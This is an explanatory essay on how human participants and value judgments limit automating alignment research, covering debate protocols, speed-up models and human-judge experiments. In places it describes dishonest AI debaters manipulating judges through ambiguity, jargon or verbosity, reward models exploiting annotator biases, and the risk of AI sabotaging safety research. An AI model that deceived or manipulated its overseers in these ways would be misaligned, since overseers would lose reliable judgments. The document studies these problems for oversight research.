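# Human participants and human value judgments as limits on automating alignment research

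## Where alignment research needs people

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want them to do. Examples include training a chatbot to admit when it lacks an answer and building a test to catch a coding agent that cheats. Capability research tries to make AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost, such as by developing a training method that raises a model's score on mathematics problems. A leading proposal for aligning very powerful systems is to give AI agents more and more of the alignment work. But part of that work involves measuring how people judge, training models on what people prefer, or relying on people's decisions about how a model ought to behave, and faster agents don't shorten the time people take to respond.

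### Basic terms

In automated alignment research, AI agents propose, run and write up much of the work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) outline how it might grow. In the early stage, agents tune methods against alignment metrics, build test environments and scan model outputs for misbehaviour, while people choose the targets. Later, the agents propose the research directions and people review the results, roughly as a funding body reviews the work it has funded.

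According to Bowkis and colleagues, capability research is easier to automate in one respect, because its results are easier to measure. Researchers train a model, run it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The corresponding measure for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a harmful action. Testing that directly is unsafe, so researchers use proxies and argue about what they show. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* drew a sharper contrast, saying that researchers can ultimately check capability progress against revenue, whereas only fallible human judgment can evaluate alignment. This probably overstates the difference, because capability research uses people as well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) credits training on human preferences with a large part in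 making language models capable and usable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses preference data, which record the model output someone preferred out of two or more. A single record might hold two summaries of the same article and a note that the annotator chose the second. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a program that predicts which output annotators would favour, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Its known weakness is that annotators also reward length, persuasiveness and agreement with their own views, so the language model learns to produce these along with the qualities developers intended.

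A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A specification might set out what the model should do when a user's instruction would harm a third party. Developers can also use written principles to generate training feedback, as in Constitutional AI, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists alongside training on human preferences. This reduces the need for human labelling but doesn't settle who chooses the principles.

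Scalable oversight methods let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger AI system. The Alignment Project, a research fund, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Debate is one scalable oversight method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. In machine learning, "debate" can also mean a group of models discussing a problem and taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate with a judge, which is the only version that matters for oversight.

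*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a debate about where a person should go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no further point, so Bali wins. The judge did not need to know anything about passport offices beforehand. This debate followed one path through a large tree of possible arguments (heat, cost, the month of the year), and it is evidence about the other paths only if the debaters are good at foreseeing which arguments would win.

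Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent adds. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the adviser defended the true statement in one session and the false one in another, and the judge could question it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary preference training, where one model tries to satisfy one rater and nobody has an incentive to point out errors.

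### Four roles

People enter this research in four capacities, and what is true of one often fails for another.

Human participants supply judgments that are themselves the data. Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts of 369 paid participants, each of whom read one AI-generated debate about a detective story and named the culprit. The researchers already knew the culprit and wanted to learn whether tricks such as padding an argument with jargon would sway readers, so a mistaken verdict was as informative as a correct one.

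Labellers supply preference data, which matters for its effect on the model, so a developer who could train an equally good model from another source would no longer need them. AI feedback is already a candidate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a method in which a language model judges the outputs and its judgments serve as the reward.

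Alignment research also needs people with the authority to decide how a model should behave, namely those who write its specification and those whom the writers consult. They supply value judgments, which are judgments about what ought to be done or preferred. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that values differ between individuals and cultures and change over time, so there is no fixed quantity to measure. An accurate forecast of what a board or a public would choose may be very useful, but it does not have the authority of a decision by that board or public.

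Researchers who assess results read a finished piece of work, increasingly one that an AI agent wrote, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about this step. They argue that many such assessments lack clear criteria and that people make systematic errors in them.

The need for participants, labellers and people with authority over a model's behaviour may limit how far alignment research can be automated. Assessment by researchers is a separate limit, though the phrase "human bottleneck" can cover both. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that exceeds the supervisor's expertise. A single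 list suits the paper's purpose of setting out a research programme in cognitive science, but it is less suited to estimating delay because the bottlenecks have different remedies. More expertise or a trustworthy AI reviewer would make verification easier but would not settle a contested value.

Human assessment and human participation also affect the pace of research differently. In the discussion under his essay, Carlsmith quotes his own suggestion that a fully automated research process could run ahead while people read the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. If that is right, assessment need not slow the research, at least when things go well. But an experiment on human judgment can't be finished until the participants have answered, though agents can work on something else in the meantime.

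One person can hold two of these roles. For example, someone who judges debates is a participant when researchers test whether people judge well, and a labeller when researchers use the verdicts to train the debaters.

### The argument of 2019

The case for studying people as part of alignment research goes back largely to Irving and Askell. They start from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers must learn them by asking people many questions and training a model on the answers. Because people do not answer accurately, their answers add uncertainty to that already in the machine learning. People have biases and lack knowledge. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, requires knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more computation than anyone can do in their head.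 The right answer may also depend on a community's customs, as with how much of a stranger's money one ought to hand back in a trust game.

Debate is a proposal for getting past these limits, since a judge can often follow an argument that they could not have come up with. It depends on the hypothesis that the best play in the debate game, which is the argument most convincing to a human judge, yields true and useful answers. Developers train the debaters only to win, so if the hypothesis is false, nothing else in the training favors true answers.

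Whether debate works therefore depends on how the judge reasons. If a judge is biased but changes their mind when shown the bias, an honest debater can point it out, and a debater who relies on it dishonestly risks being exposed. But if a judge accepts whatever confirms their existing view, debaters who train against that judge will learn to reinforce the view, and the verdicts may be worse than they would be without a debate. On this account, debate amplifies both good and bad judgment. Irving and Askell conjecture that it works for judges above some level of ability and fails for judges below it.

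Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention when they ask whether teams of judges might do better than individuals, shows how sharp such a threshold can be. If each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of a large group is almost surely right when *p* is above one half and almost surely wrong when it is below. With 101 voters, *p* = 0.6 gives a correct majority about 98% of the time, and *p* = 0.4 about 2%. The theorem is about votes, however, and nobody has derived the debate conjecture from it. Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition" in a note and name two ways it could fail. The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They add that, if there is a threshold, it is unclear which side of it people are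 on.

They called for social scientists because of that last uncertainty. Theorists can prove that a debate protocol gives correct results for a judge with certain stated properties, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) belongs to a line of research that does this. But finding out whether people have those properties requires studying people. The Alignment Project makes the same point about stability, the requirement that a small change in the input should not drastically change the output. Researchers may be unable to prove stability for their protocols, so the fund asks for experiments with human subjects.

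Debate experiments are hard to design because the researchers must know the true answer while the judge does not, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters should know more than the judge. The debaters must also be skilled at winning, since a clumsy liar makes honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. Researchers therefore need to train debaters before they can measure judges, and may have to retrain them whenever the task changes. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science and the layperson believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a later trial the judge could interrupt with questions, and every judge identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell decline to treat either trial as data, which seems right, but the two trials suggest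 that results can depend heavily on a procedural detail that no one would have thought to model.

They also could not rule out that training a very capable system on human answers would require thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions.

The argument shows that researchers must study people if people are to be the judges. It has a gap today because a developer can use a model as the judge instead, and how well a model judges is a question about software. But the developer still needs some reason to believe that the model's verdicts agree with what people would endorse on reflection, and it is hard to see how to get one without asking people at some point.

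### From human debaters to model judges

In 2019, AI systems could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. This would let research on the judge begin before AI systems could debate well enough. The judge also had to be a person, because the research was about human judges.

Models have since replaced people as debaters. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The Alignment Project still recommends human stand-ins for protocols that models cannot yet carry out. People were always the poorer choice for other protocols. For example, one form of cross-examination needs a snapshot of a debater's state of mind partway through the argument, and experimenters cannot fully reproduce that with a person.

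Researchers already use models as judges, though whether models can fill that role is still an open question. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, entirely on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models, which suggests how much easier model decisions are to collect. Liu and colleagues used six language models as simulated participants to screen their debates before any person saw one. They kept a manipulated debate only if the manipulation moved at least one model toward the favoured side and moved none away. The screening saves money, but the 369 human readers would never have seen a manipulation that works on people but moves none of the six models.

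The right standard for a simulated judge depends on its role. A study of human error needs simulated answers that closely match those of the people simulated, including their mistakes, so a model that is right more often than people are is unsuitable. A developer who wants a training signal may prefer the more accurate judge and care little whether it resembles people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on model judges, so a laboratory that had run only the model half would have reached a different conclusion about debate.

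Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether simulated people can take over the human step, in which roles, and how anyone could check this without going back to real people. The second is how much waiting for people, where simulated ones can't replace them, slows alignment research as a whole compared with capability research that has its own agents and waits for fewer people.

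## Formal models of how much a slow human step costs

Suppose AI agents take over all the work in a research project that doesn't involve waiting for people. How much sooner the project finishes depends on the human-bound share, *h*, which is the fraction of the original calendar time spent waiting for people that faster agents do not shorten, and on *a*, which is how many times faster everything else runs.

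If the project used to take one unit of time, the waiting still takes *h*, and the rest, which used to take 1 − *h*, now takes (1 − *h*)/*a*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*)

As *a* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/*h*. This is Amdahl's law from computer science, which describes a program when only part of it can be split among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work, where agents replace the processors and decisions that need human judgment replace the part that can't be split.

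In a hypothetical 12-week study, researchers spend 3 weeks waiting for participants, so *h* = 0.25. If agents do the other nine weeks' work ten times faster, that work takes 0.9 weeks and the whole study takes 3.9. If they do it a hundred times faster, the study takes 3.09 weeks, so the second tenfold gain in speed saves only 0.81 weeks. Halving the wait while agents remain ten times faster would save 1.5 weeks, bringing the study down to 2.4.

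A capability project that spends only 2% of its time waiting for people gains far more from fast agents than the study with participants does. But capability projects also wait for computing power. If that wait takes another 20% of the project's time and faster agents do not shorten it, the project's advantage nearly disappears.

| Illustrative project | Share of time not shortened | Speed-up at *a* = 10 | Speed-up at *a* = 100 | Limit |
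|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment study with participants | 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Capability project | 2% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 |
| Capability project that also waits for compute | 22% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Alignment study that also waits for compute | 45% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The last row matters because many alignment studies also train models, such as the debaters in debate experiments. If both projects wait equally for compute, the capability project still gains about twice as much as the alignment study at *a* = 100, compared with nearly nine times as much when neither waits. A compute shortage therefore narrows the gap considerably, but closes it only if alignment research needs much less compute than capability research.

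Some evidence suggests that capability research also has long waits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The estimate measures compute, though, so it is only weak evidence of how many days researchers spent waiting.

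### When the formula misleads

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that modern computers no longer fit the law's assumption of a fixed division between the two parts of the work. Research groups can also change this division.

Human studies can run in parallel. At *a* = 10, the study above needs 0.9 weeks of agents' work and 3 weeks of waiting for participants. If agents start the next study during the wait, they can finish one every 0.9 weeks, with three or four waiting on participants at once. Each study still takes 3.9 weeks, but the number finished per year rises in proportion to the agents' speed until participants or the money to pay them run short. Running studies in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the result of the one before. Four such studies take 48 weeks without agents, 15.6 weeks with agents ten times faster, and at least 12 weeks however fast the agents are.

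Waiting for participants also adds no time to a study while researchers have other work to do. Suppose that three of the nine weeks of other work, say writing the analysis code, can go on while participants answer. Without agents the study then takes 9 weeks and the researchers are never idle, so a manager who logged idle time would set *h* to zero and expect a tenfold speed-up. With agents ten times faster, the earlier work takes 0.6 weeks and the code is ready two days later, but the participants still take three weeks. The study takes 3.6 weeks, a speed-up of 2.5. The formula overestimates the speed-up here because the wait starts to delay the study once agents speed up the work that used to fill it. Because agent labour is cheap, agents can partly make up for this by preparing the follow-up work for every likely result before the answers come in, then throwing most of it away.

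The remaining work also will not all speed up equally. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. If they are right, *a* is large for easy tasks and smaller for others, so a single value will overstate how much agents help with a hard project.

The largest distortion comes from treating the list of projects as fixed. Suppose 100 teams have one project each, and 20 of the projects need people and have *h* = 0.25, while the other 80 don't need people. Each team that finishes starts another project of the same kind. At *a* = 10, the 80 teams complete 800 projects in the time they used to need for 80, and the other 20 teams complete about 62. Total output rises by a factor of 8.6, close to the full tenfold, so by that measure the human step hardly matters. But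 the share of finished projects that involve people falls from 20% to about 7%. At *a* = 100 it is below 1%, even though no team has moved away from human studies.

Liang gives a general form of this idea, which he calls Gustafson's law: people with faster machines take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the old work sooner. Liang thinks it holds only for routine work. In his model, a project consists of many small decisions, and a fixed fraction of them are new enough that the agent can't guess what its user wants. Bigger projects contain more of these decisions, so human effort grows in proportion to project size. Liang simulated an agent that got more decisions right and caught 80% of its own mistakes. Human effort per decision fell from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but total effort still grew in proportion to project size. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it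 isn't independent evidence for them. The simulation also covers only the effort of specifying and checking, and Liang notes that waits such as user interviews and clinical trials add to this.

### Whether one kind of work can replace the other

Whether a fall from 20% to 7% is a loss depends on whether the other 93% can substitute for human studies. Some alignment work may do so. If researchers learned to detect deception from a model's internals, they would have less need to know whether people can spot it in a debate. Other work is of little use without human studies. Proofs about debate protocols, for example, rely on assumptions about judges that someone has to test on real people, and more proofs would not remove that need.

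Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At *σ* = 0, a project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and a surplus of one is wasted. At higher values, more of one can make up for less of the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses *σ* to calculate a ceiling on AI research output. In the model, AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest, so researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks as AI takes over others. If *h* now stands for the share of tasks that only people can do, even unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

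At *σ* = 0 this is again Amdahl's limit, so *h* = 0.25 allows at most a fourfold gain. For the same quarter of the tasks, the maximum gain is 16 times at *σ* = 0.5, 35 times at 0.61 (Tadepalli's baseline) and about 3,500 times at 0.83 (the top of Tadepalli's range). Research approaches these limits only as AI labour becomes unlimited. At the baseline, with ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the model gives a gain of about nine times.

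A ceiling that could be anywhere from 4 to 3,500 is not much use as a forecast, and the evidence for *σ* is thin. The baseline comes from Epoch AI's model of automation across the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), which presents that model, calls its treatment of how AI and human labour combine "quite simplified" because it rests on a single fixed number. None of the estimates Tadepalli draws on concerns alignment research. His human labour also consists of researchers, who can move to whatever tasks remain, whereas participants in a study can't speed up its data collection by concentrating on it.

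Tadepalli nevertheless expects human-only tasks to hold back AI research less than the cost of running AI does. In the baseline estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold. The amount of research that AI does per unit of computing roughly doubles over the same interval. It grew more slowly than the ceiling in 80% of simulations that varied the inputs.

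This optimism about the human share does not carry over well to work with participants. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, and that this length keeps growing. The estimates are based on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a study of human judgment needs people however short the task is, and an AI that can work alone for a month is no closer to replacing them. If some part of *h* never shrinks, the ceiling stops rising. Tadepalli's model then produces what economists call the Baumol effect, in which the automated tasks keep improving but total progress slows to the pace of the tasks that still need people.

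Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result when AI helps with only one part of an algorithm. They measure an algorithm's efficiency, *A*, by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of capability. If two necessary processes have efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂ and their computing requirements add up, then 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. Substituting *h* for 1/*A*₁ and (1 − *h*)/*a* for 1/*A*₂ gives the speed-up formula. If AI improves only the second process, overall efficiency rises until the first process accounts for most of the computing, then stalls near *A*₁. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary rise a growth spurt.

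The paper lists several other things that could hold back capability research: human research labour, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training, and good data. It does not list human participants separately. Labellers could count under data, and the paper suggests that AI may be able to help supply the data that developers use after a model's initial training. According to the paper, attempts to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

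Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, whatever the bottlenecks, AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or compute only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point added roughly 9% over the past two years, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up. They think these reports are probably too high, but also that the effect per point is growing. In a short METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors write that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of the bottlenecks and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

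Economic theory also leaves open how much a slow human step slows research overall. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts older work, in which the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth, with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That condition is much more plausible for coding than for studies with human participants.

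### A forecast for ten research areas

None of these models separates alignment research from capability research. One forecaster on a discussion forum tried to separate them by asking which areas of AI research will become ten times faster first. The forecast covers five areas of safety research (interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, control of untrusted AI systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities) and five of capability research (pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, software that lets models act as agents, and the efficiency of training and running models).

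The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings meaning easier automation, and took a weighted average. The ratings combine the forecaster's judgment with that of three chatbots, with more weight on the forecaster's. Averages over the five areas on each side show where the difference comes from.

| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
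| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The two most heavily weighted factors nearly offset each other, because capability research has much clearer feedback but also depends much more on compute. Most of the remaining difference between safety and capability scores comes from insight, incentives and the risk of sabotage. Scores also vary widely within each group. Safety areas range from 4.04 for alignment theory to 5.93 for dangerous-capability tests, and capability areas range from 5.37 for pre-training algorithms to 7.35 for agent software. Scalable oversight,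 the safety area that relies most on human judges, scored 4.76, below every capability area.

The forecaster spent about a week on the forecast and is very uncertain about the weights. More importantly, the forecast leaves out human bottlenecks within the research process and how far work can run in parallel, so the low score for scalable oversight does not include time spent waiting for people. Including that time would probably widen the gap, but the size of the change would depend on a weight that would be as much of a guess as the others.

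A commenter objected to the ratings for task length. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, researchers can no longer test an improvement by running the system on a few hard tasks, because each test takes too long. They must either speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute. Safety researchers already depend on such substitutes. The commenter made exceptions for pre-training, where a good quick measure already exists, and for efficiency work, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged. He later decided that the point belonged under feedback, which is weighted more heavily in the forecast.

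If the commenter is right, capability projects will spend a growing share of their time on tests that faster thinking alone does not shorten. This would still differ from waiting for participants, because developers can shorten the tests by making models run faster.

### How few human judgments oversight needs

Researchers can also reduce *h* itself by asking people fewer questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how few a debate needs. The debate is about a yes-or-no question on an input of *n* bits. The debaters have unlimited computing power and can write transcripts of any length. The judge reads individual bits of the input or transcript, and can choose each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, in the worst case, for the honest debater to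 be able to win every time.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose that a circuit of *m* simple logic gates would compute the answer. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, accepts her account or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be false, and Bob can name it, but he can't name a false step if they are all correct. The judge checks only the gate Bob names, reading its number, its two inputs and its output. This takes about log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a circuit of a million gates.

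Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the technique to the judge's own work. If a judge would otherwise need a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write that calculation out and Bob can challenge one step of it. So any question that debate can settle with an efficient judge needs only a number of queries proportional to log *n*. These are the questions in the class PSPACE/poly, roughly those that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory and some fixed advice for each length of input. The judge can't do much better, because *q* queries, each chosen using the earlier answers, can reach at most about 2^*q* different places, and all *n* bits of the input may matter.

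Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the complexity of the problem. That figure is log₂ of a million. Their proof allows for somewhat more, because the number of queries depends on the size of the calculation the judge would otherwise have to do. The number still grows very slowly, and a calculation with a trillion gates would take about 43 queries.

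Such a saving would matter most to developers who need a steady supply of verdicts for training. In a single study, the wait would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of questions, because part of it does not depend on how many questions people answer. If approval and recruitment take two of the three weeks in the illustrative study, asking a tenth as many questions cuts the wait only to 2.1 weeks.

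The result also depends on demanding assumptions. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would need so few queries. They also leave open what happens when the judge must answer questions about human values, which can't be checked against a logic table. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2026) comes closer to this case with a protocol for problems that split into parts in a sufficiently stable way. The protocol treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult without using any knowledge of how the judgment is made. Brown-Cohen proves that no other protocol with the same restriction can do better on any given problem of this kind, so improving the debate's design can't keep reducing the need for human judgments.

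Each answer also matters more when the judge is asked fewer queries. If the judge gets the single disputed step wrong, the debate gives the wrong answer, and nothing else in the transcript can correct it. Measuring how often people get such steps right takes many participants, even if the finished protocol needs only one judge.

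## Experiments with human judges

To measure how often people judge debates correctly, researchers stage debates on questions they know the answers to and show them to judges who haven't been told the answers. The share of correct verdicts means little by itself, because a judge may have known the answer already or might have done just as well by trusting a single adviser. Most experiments therefore record what judges believed beforehand, or compare debate with another kind of help.

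### How researchers build a debate experiment

The known answers can come from fiction, from specialist knowledge or from a text that only the debaters have read. Liu and colleagues used short detective stories with published solutions. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters who could read a science-fiction story argued over a comprehension question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments.

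Judges who know part of the subject can make an oversight method look better than it is. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, reported that people who consulted a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy can produce better answers than the person or the chatbot alone without anyone weighing an argument, but it stops working once the chatbot knows everything the person does.

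How hard the test is depends on the comparison condition. In ordinary consultancy, a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, and a protocol has to beat that to be worth using. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any protocol had beaten simply believing the model.

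Experimenters handle prior belief in different ways. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate, and arranged the topics so that about half the judges started out wrong. This let them count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) recruited people for their mainstream or skeptical views and showed them claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Liu and colleagues did not account for prior belief, which matters less in their study because judges would have no prior opinion about a fictional theft.

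Experiments usually measure judges' confidence as well as their accuracy, since a judge who is wrong is harder to correct when certain than when unsure. Recchia and colleagues had participants state a probability *p* for each answer and analysed the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a move from 90% to 99% is several times larger than one from 50% to 59%.

### Early experiments

Experiments with people exposed weaknesses in debate before they showed much benefit. The Alignment Project describes studies at OpenAI, published in 2020, in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or by making arguments whose flaws were very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity. Theorists have since designed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, to address the hidden flaws, and The Alignment Project has asked for experiments testing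 it with human participants.

Parrish and colleagues ran the next well-known experiments in 2022, using reading-comprehension questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates were short, the participants did not have full access to the information, and reading a debate did not make judges more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

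These results don't contradict each other, but the experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the advantage in hidden-text experiments to debaters showing the judge evidence from the passage. If that is right, an opponent helps by supplying the lines that the adviser left out. This is encouraging for cases where a judge lacks information, but less informative about cases where the judge has all the evidence and can't follow it. The latter may be the more common problem when people supervise a very capable system.

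### Persuasive style in detective debates

Liu and colleagues asked whether a debater can win votes through style alone. In one of their four stories, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels, which leave marks in the carpet. The other suspect in the debate, Colonel Barrow, is innocent but wore a baggy suit with large pockets. For each story's debate, they chose the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most.

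Two language models then argued, one accusing the culprit and the other the innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches: an account of the scene, an accusation and a rebuttal. Participants read the debate but not the story.

The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles, each aimed at a known bias:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps tying later reasoning back to the facts it stated in its opening.
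- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a faulty form of argument, such as presenting two options as if there were no others.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic vocabulary that adds nothing to the reasoning.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and more supporting detail than the argument needs.

Each story had one plain debate and four versions for each style. The culprit's accuser used the style in two of these versions, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other two. With four stories and four styles, this made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Because each style appeared equally often on the true and the false side, the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

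Four hundred people finished the study, each reading one debate. The researchers excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 297 readers of manipulated debates and 72 readers of plain ones. The share of readers who sided with the first speaker was 67% when that speaker used one of the styles and 50% when the second speaker used one. The reported shift of 8.6 percentage points is half the gap between those figures, as estimated by a logistic regression.

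| Style | Readers of manipulated debates | Shift toward the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but none of the four styles is significant alone, and the study gives no reason to think that one works better than another. With *n* readers split evenly between the two sides, the standard error of the shift is roughly 0.5/√*n*, or 5.8 points for 74 readers. Detecting a true shift of 8.6 points 80% of the time would take about 265 readers per style, and more after correcting for four tests. In the verbosity test, the wordy side got one additional supporting reason as well as more words, so some readers may have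 responded sensibly to the reason.

In the plain debates, 71% of readers sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a persuasive style. Compared with the plain debates, the whole effect therefore came from the second speaker, whose use of a persuasive style cut the first speaker's share by 21 points. Averaging the two sides hides this difference, though it may be due to chance because only 72 people read plain debates. The study gives good evidence that it matters which side uses the style, but weaker evidence that a style helps a debater who is already ahead.

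About 51% of those who read a plain debate named the culprit, roughly the same as if they had guessed. This is partly because they had to choose between the culprit and the most suspicious innocent person. The study therefore can't show how much manipulation would hurt in a setting where debate otherwise works.

Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the opponent's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent never had a chance to say that the jargon was empty or that a third explanation existed. Their conclusion that style can sway judgment even when the other side has a chance to respond therefore overstates what they tested. The 8.6 points measure how far style moves readers when nobody objects to it, whereas Irving and Askell's case for debate rests on honest debaters raising such objections.

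Such objections might help, since the 88 readers who correctly identified which side had used a persuasive style sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after readers gave their verdicts, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Readers were also poor at detecting bias. About 55% reported noticing it in the manipulated debates, and 49% reported it in the plain ones, where the researchers had added none.

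Speaking order seems to have had a larger effect than any style. Readers were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story always had the same speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder. The same problem affects the finding that readers who cited physical evidence were right more often (77% against 46%). Most of the difference comes from the necklace story, where noticing the heel marks solves the case. In the story about a missing quarterback, readers who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

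### What the model screening does to the result

Six language models screened the manipulated debates, and the researchers regenerated any that failed, so the 8.6-point figure covers only manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. First attempts in the same styles would probably have moved people less. The researchers did not select debates by how people reacted, so the figure is a fair estimate for these 68 debates, but it could be well below what a debater would achieve by trying many versions on people and keeping the best.

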